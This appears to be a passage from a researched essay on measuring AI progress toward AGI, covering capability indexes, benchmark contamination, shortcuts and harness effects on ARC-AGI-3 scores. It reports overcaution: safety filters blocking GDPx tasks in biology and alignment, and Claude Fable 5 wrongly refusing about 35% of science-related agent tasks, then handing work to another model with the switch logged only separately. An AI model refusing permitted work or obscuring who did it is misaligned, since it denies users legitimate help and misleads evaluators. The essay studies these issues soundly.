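ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

A simplified example shows how the index compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a middling model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The formula then places the easy benchmark's difficulty about 20 points below the model's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty level with it. An old model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark is therefore about 20 points below the middling model, and a new model that scores 88% on the hard benchmark is about 20 points above it. The new model leads the old one by about 40 points, although they share no benchmark. The real index does this for all its models and benchmarks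 at once and estimates the uncertainty in each capability.

### Why the scale has no point for AGI

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every *C* and every *D* would not change its predictions, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale has no maximum, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

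The ECI is meant to be an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere. This assumes that scores follow the S-shaped curve in the formula. Even if they do, a claim such as "60% of the way to AGI" also needs two agreed end points, which the index does not have. A rise from 150 to 170 is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but there is no way to calculate what fraction of the remaining distance to AGI it covers.

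One way to mark a human level would be to put people on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries this with several tiers of human performance, but calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its games were much easier for people than for models that could outscore most people on a mathematics exam. No single position for people on the scale would fit both results. The post therefore extends the model to four abilities. This describes people and machines more accurately, but it can again leave two systems unranked, because each may score higher on a different ability.

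Unlike the geometric mean, the ECI also hardly lowers scores for a weakness that every model shares. If every model scores near zero on a test of long-term memory, the statistical model will assign the test a very high difficulty, and the result will hardly change any model's capability score. An ability that none of the 41 benchmarks tests has no effect on the score. A high ECI is therefore good evidence that a model is ahead of other models on the kinds of tasks people have turned into benchmarks, but it can hide a weakness common to all the models.

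### Where the published rankings differ

Small differences in the ECI may not reflect a real difference in capability. In data published by Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, but their 90% intervals overlapped (159.3 to 165.8 and 158.9 to 164.7). A newer version of the method estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. This probability includes uncertainty that a simple ranking omits, but only the uncertainty within the statistical model. It doesn't account for the possibility that a single scale is not enough to measure capability.

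The ranking of systems can change even within one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering. Someone who thinks programming ability matters most for reaching AGI could reasonably reverse Epoch's ranking.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a new overall record of 174 in early November. In two other rankings later that month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put Fable first in its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable, on GDPx, their benchmark of difficult professional work.

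| Measure | OpenAI model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, overall | **GPT-6 Astra: 166** | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 |
| ECI, software engineering | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | **Claude Fable 5.1: 167** |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-6.2 Astra: second | **Claude Fable 5.2: first** |
| Artificial Analysis robotics preview | **GPT-6.2 Astra: 79** | Claude Fable 5.2: 75 |
| GDPx | **GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3%** | Claude Fable 5.2: 16.4% |

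The rankings also differ below the top two. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 to 59 on the Intelligence Index but scored lower on GDPx, with 10.9% to Opus's 12%.

The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. GDPx concentrates on selected fields, and a model can be strong in these and weaker elsewhere. Chance may also play a part, since Astra's lead over Fable amounts to only about six of the 206 tasks.

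Rankings also depend on scoring rules. Safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit for incomplete work. They consider either version defensible. A refusal makes a model less useful to a biologist, but it is poor evidence that the model doesn't know the biology. OpenAI led both versions, so filters do not explain why Astra came first. Rankings can also change with the harness, even when the models and tasks stay the same.

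A model can also lead an index without reaching a threshold. The two models at the top of the ECI were among those that fell short in Hong's test of office work.

### Why definitions matter more near the goal

People did not need to settle these disagreements to see that GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4. It scored at least as high on every ability in the published profiles, and it would be hard to find a reasonable definition that reversed the order. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the situation to a drive to the Bay Area. For someone starting in New York, it hardly matters whether the destination is San Francisco or San Jose, because the route is almost the same for thousands of miles. But for someone in Palo Alto, which lies between the two cities, driving towards one means driving away from the other.

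Definitions of AGI can diverge in the same way. A developer aiming at OpenAI's definition might now work on robots, because much paid work is physical. One aiming at Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would prioritize long-term memory, and one following Chollet would try to make models learn from less experience. Developers have limited staff and computing power, and progress on one of these goals may do little for the others.

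*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar comparison with a holiday in New York and concludes, more boldly, that people now dispute whether AGI has arrived because AI is already so close that the term has lost its meaning. Disagreement about definitions is weak evidence for this, since Legg and Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence in 2007, when no machine was near the human level on most of them. Stronger evidence is that people now apply their definitions to the same existing models and reach opposite verdicts.

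## Shortcuts that raise scores without general ability

People who rank AI systems by test scores assume that a higher-scoring system is at least as close to AGI as a lower-scoring one. In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore gave a reason to doubt this. They believed that researchers broadly accepted some tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree, but had no good test for partial progress. Candidates included the coffee test, answering questions about a story, and learning any video game from experience. For each, some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected that someone could build a narrow program to pass it.

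Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that this was more than a failure of imagination. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human-level general intelligence needs many parts that work together.
2. A system with only some of these parts performs poorly.
3. For any single task, a simpler system built for that task does better than the incomplete general system.
4. Tests of partial progress therefore favour the wrong systems.

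They illustrate it with an imaginary AGI that needs ten components. With eight of them the system is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They don't claim that there are exactly ten components or only one route to AGI. They think purpose-built systems do better because a component that must work with many others is more complicated than one that works alone. In OpenCog, Goertzel's own AGI project, making a process fit with the others usually took more work than building a similar one to work alone.

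Goertzel gave text compression as an example in the comments on the post. A program with a humanlike understanding of language could compress text very well, because it could predict what comes next. But the easiest way to beat the current record slightly is to adjust an existing compression program, which in his view isn't progress toward AGI.

### Small solvers and general models

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel co-wrote, says that using Watson's technology in a call centre would have required substantial reprogramming. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

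A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet designed to be hard for purpose-built programs. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. The table compares it with general language models of the time. The Tiny Recursive Model's scores are on the public evaluation puzzles.

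| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The Tiny Recursive Model beat DeepSeek R1 with about a hundred-thousandth of its parameters. If their scores measured closeness to AGI, it would have been the closer of the two, yet it can't write a letter or answer a question about history. Even its skill at puzzles is narrow. The variant that did best on very hard Sudokus solved 87.4% of them but none of the mazes in another test. CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after training only on the puzzle it was solving.

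But the table also contains evidence against the argument, because Grok 4 beat the specialist on both tests. GPT-6.2 Astra later did slightly better on ARC-AGI-2 than the best entry in the 2026 competition. Similarly, researchers used to build separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, but general language models now do all three, usually better. Under the argument's third step, an incomplete general system should have lost to a simpler specialist on each of these tasks.

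The claim that incomplete systems perform poorly has not held up well either. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, yet it could write software and solve hard mathematical problems. The evidence from brain injuries is mixed. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented that damage to various areas can impair working memory, which suggests that many parts of the brain have to work together. He added that self-control and decision-making each consist of separate abilities, and that an injury can damage one without the others.

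A defender could reply that memory is not one of the essential parts, or that language models are very broad specialists rather than incomplete AGIs. Without a list of the essential parts, no result could count against this reply.

The argument also excuses a project with no results. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that researchers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results", since two-thirds of an AGI may be as useless as two-thirds of a brain. They say they don't want to avoid testing and would celebrate a good measure of partial progress. They are right that a lack of results doesn't prove that a project's approach is wrong. But a project with the right approach and one with the wrong approach would look the same, so the argument gives no reason to believe in either.

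A high score on a single task that developers know in advance is weak evidence of general ability until the tester has ruled out easier ways of getting it. On an email list, Russell Wallace answered Goertzel that a useful test would have to combine many different tasks. Anyone trying to pass it with specialist systems would need one for each task, and could not prepare them if the tasks were secret.

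### Clever Hans

A shortcut produces a good score without the ability that the tester wants to measure. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences in Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with a hoof. His owner was not cheating, and Hans could often answer strangers too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner. People tensed slightly while they waited and relaxed when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment.

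In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that relied on a shortcut. It recognised horses accurately in a standard set of photographs, but about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the same photographer's tag, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Hans and the classifier had each found something that reliably earned a reward, and neither was deceiving anyone. Both investigations worked by changing one condition, which was whether the questioner knew the answer in Hans's case and the tag in the classifier's, and checking whether performance changed. Asking Hans more questions under the original conditions would not have shown Pfungst what the horse was relying on.

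### Cues in the questions

Language models can pick up cues in the wording of a question, the answer options or the examiner's choice of numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model may do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

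A model can also use one real ability to pass a test of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines BBQ, a test of social bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A careful reader gets this right whether or not they hold stereotypes about men and women. Across 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

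### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, is an example of contamination combined with faulty questions. A model receives a real complaint about open-source software and has to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500.

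OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a detail that the task did not mention, such as a particular function name, and rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for features that the task did not specify.

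That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only three points above the record. Near that score, a model can gain more from memorized requirements of the hidden tests than from better programming.

OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 was relying on recalled information to solve test problems. The model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

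To check more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models for up to 15 turns per problem and try to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and the fix, including line numbers.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how many points they gained, because OpenAI published examples but no corrected scores. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of its benchmark collection. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of recall with its method.

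### What happens when testers change the questions

Testers can estimate the effect of contamination by changing the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on the original questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then on reworded versions. Most models did worse as the wording moved further from the original. The largest average drops, about 20 percentage points, were in law and ethics.

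Some of that loss may occur because the indirect version is harder for anyone, since legal questions depend on exact wording. Giving both versions to people as well would help separate this effect from that of memory.

MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, changes the task itself. It takes 89 problems from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and alters the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the results for two Chinese models:

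| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

Both models scored much lower on the changed tasks, although those tasks may also be somewhat harder. They still kept more than four-fifths of their original scores, even though they could not have memorised the tasks in that form. Familiarity seems to have inflated the original scores but not to account for most of them.

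Another approach is to test for memorisation directly. The MMLU study hid parts of questions, such as one of the answer options, and asked the models to supply them. On average across the models, it flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. This figure is probably too high, because it counts partial matches, and models can sometimes guess an option they have never seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied a similar check to newly written questions. According to the paper, patterns in some of these questions may have helped models guess the hidden option.

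Checks for memorized questions can also find little evidence of them. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of its longer questions and asked them to continue. The models did not consistently reproduce the rest, even when told the exam and year. However, a model that can't recite a question may still have learned something from it.

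*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to models' training data. Even a single copy was enough to push the models' prediction error on the test below the supposed minimum for training on clean data. The researchers suspect that harder problems would need more copies for the same gain in score.

### Familiarity without the test items

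ARC-AGI's official test puzzles are secret, but secrecy did not fully protect the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues noticed this while checking a Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers present each puzzle as rows of digits and mention neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code that ARC uses. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training to recognise the format from the digits alone.

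Chollet and colleagues argue that the public and secret puzzles are similar enough for practice on one set to help with the other, so the model need not have seen any secret puzzle. They could not tell whether Google had trained on ARC material deliberately, or how many points the model gained. The test was supposed to measure how well a system copes with something unfamiliar, but the model already knew the format. Still, it would go too far to call all of this a shortcut, since people also get better at puzzles by practising and still have to work out each new rule.

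Developers can also fit their systems to a benchmark without training on it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams try to improve a popular score, they keep the techniques that suit that benchmark. If a hundred teams each try ten methods and keep whichever scores best, some of the winning methods will have won because they suit quirks of the questions, even though every team acted honestly.

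### Substitutes for a missing ability

A system's design may let it get the right answer by a different route than a person would need. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples.

One shortcut is to paste old material into a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) to make up for missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of material. If a project produces 50,000 words a week, then after 20 weeks the model has to take in a million words to answer a one-line question.

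The other shortcut is using web search in place of recall. A model that often misremembers facts can raise its quiz score by looking them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no growing memory of its own experiences. A search engine can find public facts, such as the population of Mongolia, but it can't find what a client said on the phone on Tuesday.

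One objection is that people use substitutes too. Someone with a poor memory can keep their appointments by using a diary. The approach of Burnell and colleagues ignores the mechanism, so a substitute that works everywhere counts as the ability.

The objection is right if the substitute works everywhere, but a short test can't establish that. A long context window and a lasting memory give the same result when the tester asks about an address mentioned an hour ago. They may give different results when the tester waits six months, adds a thousand unrelated conversations, and asks about a preference the user mentioned only once. Search and recall also give different results when the information is private or the connection is down. Testers can therefore look for the conditions in which a substitute fails without deciding whether it is "real" memory. If those conditions never matter to anyone,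 testers have little reason to deduct points.

### Quirks that lower scores

A system's design can also make it look less capable than it is. Language models, for example, receive text as tokens, which hide the individual letters of a word. If a tester used letter counting as a general test of attention to detail, the model would lose points because of the form of its input. The failure is real and matters to anyone who wants help with a crossword, but it supports few conclusions about the model's other abilities.

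Rules about the form of an answer can have a similar effect. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require structured output, such as a particular data format, which is itself difficult for some models. A model that solves the problem but puts the answer in the wrong place scores zero, just like a model that can't solve it.

This can even change which model comes first. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study. On four benchmarks that accept only an exact match to a written answer, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples of the expected answers and Desai and colleagues had not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the exact figures mean little, but the order changed even though the models and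 questions were the same.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

These problems would matter less if test makers routinely checked for them. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024 and selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts examined how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

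- 78% of the papers defined the ability or behaviour they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested.
- 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, which makes contamination more likely.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 32% compared their results with a human baseline.
- 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

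The review counted even modest support as evidence of validity, such as a statement that the design reflects what users want. The coding also required judgment, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most quoted ones. Even so, roughly half of published benchmarks come with no argument that they measure what their names suggest.

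A benchmark can be useful despite such gaps. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of that kind of mathematics, although contamination has probably raised its scores over time. They are more cautious about using it to measure general logical reasoning.

### Remedies

The most common remedy is to keep the questions secret, as in Burnell and colleagues' protocol. OpenAI now also favours tasks that experts write privately, as in GDPval. This prevents a model from memorising the answers as long as the questions stay secret. But secrecy can fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a report by Schaeffer and Räuker that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled the rules of hidden tests. Secrecy also offers little protection against practice on similar public questions, as the ARC puzzles show. And outsiders can't inspect secret tests for faults. OpenAI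 could publish examples of the errors in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public.

Testers can also change the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise. A computer can generate new versions for every test, so memorising old answers doesn't help. But a developer can train a model on thousands of generated variations. Rewording a question exposes a model that has memorised the sentence, but not one that has memorised a method for that type of problem. Larger changes to the task catch more shortcuts, but they make comparison with the original less exact.

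Another remedy, supported by Desai and colleagues' results, is to test each ability in several formats. They compared multiple-choice, exact-match and AI-judged tests of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests. Two tests tended to rank models similarly if they used the same format, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same concept. Refusing a request is not an ability in the usual sense, so the result may be weaker for tests of ability alone. Still, five multiple-choice tests of reasoning are poorer evidence of that ability than five tests in different formats.

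The remaining remedy is to examine how a system reaches its answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a public version of the Tiny Recursive Model. The network receives a label for each puzzle along with the grids, and it learns how to use the label during training. The researchers changed the labels on 400 puzzles and kept the grids the same.

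| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Correct label, vote over 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle | 40.00% |
| Correct label, one attempt, no vote | 29.25% |
| Blank label, with the vote | 0% |
| Random label, with the vote | 0% |

The network could not infer a rule from the examples alone. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program for one puzzle, though they did not confirm this by examining the network's internals. They stress that the network had not simply memorised the answers. The repeated revision that gives the model its name also contributed little. The model solved 38.25% of the puzzles after one round, and further rounds added about two percentage points. Someone who saw only the 40% score could easily have credited the network with deep step-by-step reasoning.

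*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested people and three commercial models on ARC-like puzzles, asking them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged the rules by hand. A correct grid with a wrong rule suggests that the solver relied on an accidental pattern, which the score alone would not show. The method does not require access to a model's internals, but it is slow, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used.

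In the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore said a coffee-making robot would impress him only if its makers could show how it had learned the skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it gradually, as if it were learning. A full record of the robot's training would expose that trick, but the companies with the strongest models keep most of their training data secret.

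## Whether the model or the whole system is being tested

A score can also depend on software outside the model, called the harness. A language model takes in text and returns text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one request to the next. It can't press a key in a game or see what happens afterwards, so the harness does this for it. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games without instructions, the harness sends the model the current grid as text, along with some record of earlier turns. It looks for a move in the reply, carries it out and sends the next grid. ARC Prize's harness accepts either ordinary text that names an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action.

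The harness's record of earlier turns matters most. Suppose a model works out over ten moves that touching a blue square opens a door. If the harness passes on only the list of moves, the model has to work this out again before the eleventh move.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 43 grids.

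OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and its strategies became more coherent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

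OpenAI tested its own model on public games and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But ARC Prize soon found a large effect on the semi-private games too, using a newer model.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a company has built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

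| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper, probably because it repeated less work. For 167 combinations of game and effort level, Astra solved the game with both harnesses, and on these the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

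Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps it did more of its reasoning in visible text, which the harness kept, when it had no private reasoning. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

### How the harness changes the ranking

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a table comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the adapter and the other two from the standard harness. A footnote explained that Astra had run with two changed settings, but the comparison spread without it. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

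ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. These are the scores for the leading models of November 2026, mostly as Faisal reported them:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | No score reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* put Fable's score at 79% in November, and Faisal put it at 81.2% in December. Fable came first on the standard harness by either figure. Ranking the models by their highest reported scores would put Fable last, but only because this compares Fable without a provider adapter to two models with one.

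The adapter also reduces the gap between Astra and Gemini from 20.5 points on the standard harness to 2.5. With it, both models score so close to the maximum that the scores can hardly distinguish them. The standard harness is now more useful for ranking models, although its rankings may partly reflect how well the models write notes to themselves.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a direct comparison between companies because they all use the same interface, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Taking good notes is also a skill, and Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two of a game's mechanisms.

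OpenAI replies that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain it. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the models under a limitation that users of those products don't face. The large effect on Astra's score supports this. Using the same harness for every model isn't automatically neutral, because a model trained to write everything down would lose less when its reasoning is discarded.

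The human baseline also supports OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI. Its human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier. Under the standard harness's conditions, a person would forget every thought after each key press and have to read their own notes before the next one. The adapter's memory conditions are closer to those of the human players than the standard harness's are.

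With the adapter, outsiders have to take more on trust, because ARC Prize can read the notes in the standard harness but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A ranking based on adapters compares companies' engineering as well as their models, which is useful to a customer choosing a product but less useful to a researcher who wants to know which model learns best.

### Memory features and harnesses built for one test

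ARC Prize originally barred special harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system for the task. In a test with Duke University, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained strategies for particular games that did not transfer.

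Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, because it contains nothing about the games until the model starts to play. François Chollet made a similar distinction. Noqta reports that he would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but permit general settings that are open to everyone who uses a company's API. Astra's gain came on non-public games, which is good evidence that the settings help with more than a few known puzzles.

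Many harnesses fall between these two. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, start helper agents and revise its own instructions while it plays. An earlier version completed the early to middle stages of two Pokémon games without tools built for those games. People designed the process, but the model had to produce the memories, skills and revised instructions itself.

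*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that gives the model more direction. The model has to write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the official harness. This method is useful far beyond games, since it is roughly how a physicist works, but the model doesn't have to discover it because the harness supplies it. The score also benefits from retries, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 on the first run, using a higher effort level, and kept the better result.

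Notes from an earlier player can raise a model's score even more. In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a software company's test of its own product, a small Gemini model rose from 37% to 96% after receiving notes from GPT-5.6. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a model can learn games from nothing, and the small model was no longer doing that if the notes described the same games. Sharing notes could still save a company money, because an expensive model would have to solve each kind of problem only once.

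A practical way to tell whether a harness helps generally or only prepares the model for one test is to finalize the harness before choosing the tasks. A memory feature should still help with those tasks, but stored strategies for known games should not.

### Giving people the same tools

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally, and it may not even be possible to separate the parts. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, which nobody tests separately before calling a person intelligent.

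If a test measures the whole system, a person with a calculator counts as more intelligent than the same person without one. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. A calculator invalidates a test of mental arithmetic, but not a test of accounting, because an accountant who uses one still has to understand the accounts.

Burnell and colleagues therefore want human participants to have the same tools as the AI. In an ARC Prize experiment, another harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra built a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and doesn't compare them directly with the human baseline.

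Giving people and models the same tools can still favor the model. Most adults can't program, so a code editor would hardly change their results, while a model trained on vast amounts of code could use it immediately. The comparison would fairly test what each can do with a computer, but it would no longer isolate the ability to work out an unfamiliar game. A tester who wants to measure that ability should remove the tools from both and let both keep their memory.

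### What it means to call a model AGI

TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the adapter uses documented features that any customer can switch on. A model is also just a file of numbers until software runs it, so nobody has ever tested one entirely alone. "This model is AGI" can only mean that the model would qualify in some ordinary harness, and the claim is incomplete until someone names that harness.

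A bigger problem is that AGI has to do many different things, but a company can choose the best arrangement for each benchmark separately. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra's highest score at any effort level. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Astra also received instructions, similar to those in Codex, to avoid unnecessary files and follow the project's conventions. On ARC-AGI-3 it had its retained reasoning. Each choice is reasonable, and OpenAI disclosed them, but the scores in the column headed "GPT-6 Astra" don't all come from the same system. A claim to AGI needs a single arrangement that does well on everything, or a system that chooses its own settings. If engineers have to rebuild the harness for each new kind of task, as they would have had to reprogram Watson for a call centre, the engineers are supplying part of the generality.

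A score reported under one model's name can include another model's work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Fable wrongly flagged science questions as risky and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, and only a separate log recorded the switch. The evaluators reported results both for the tasks Fable did alone and with Opus's work included. The combined score is useful to customers who will get the same switch, but only the tasks Fable did alone are evidence about Fable.

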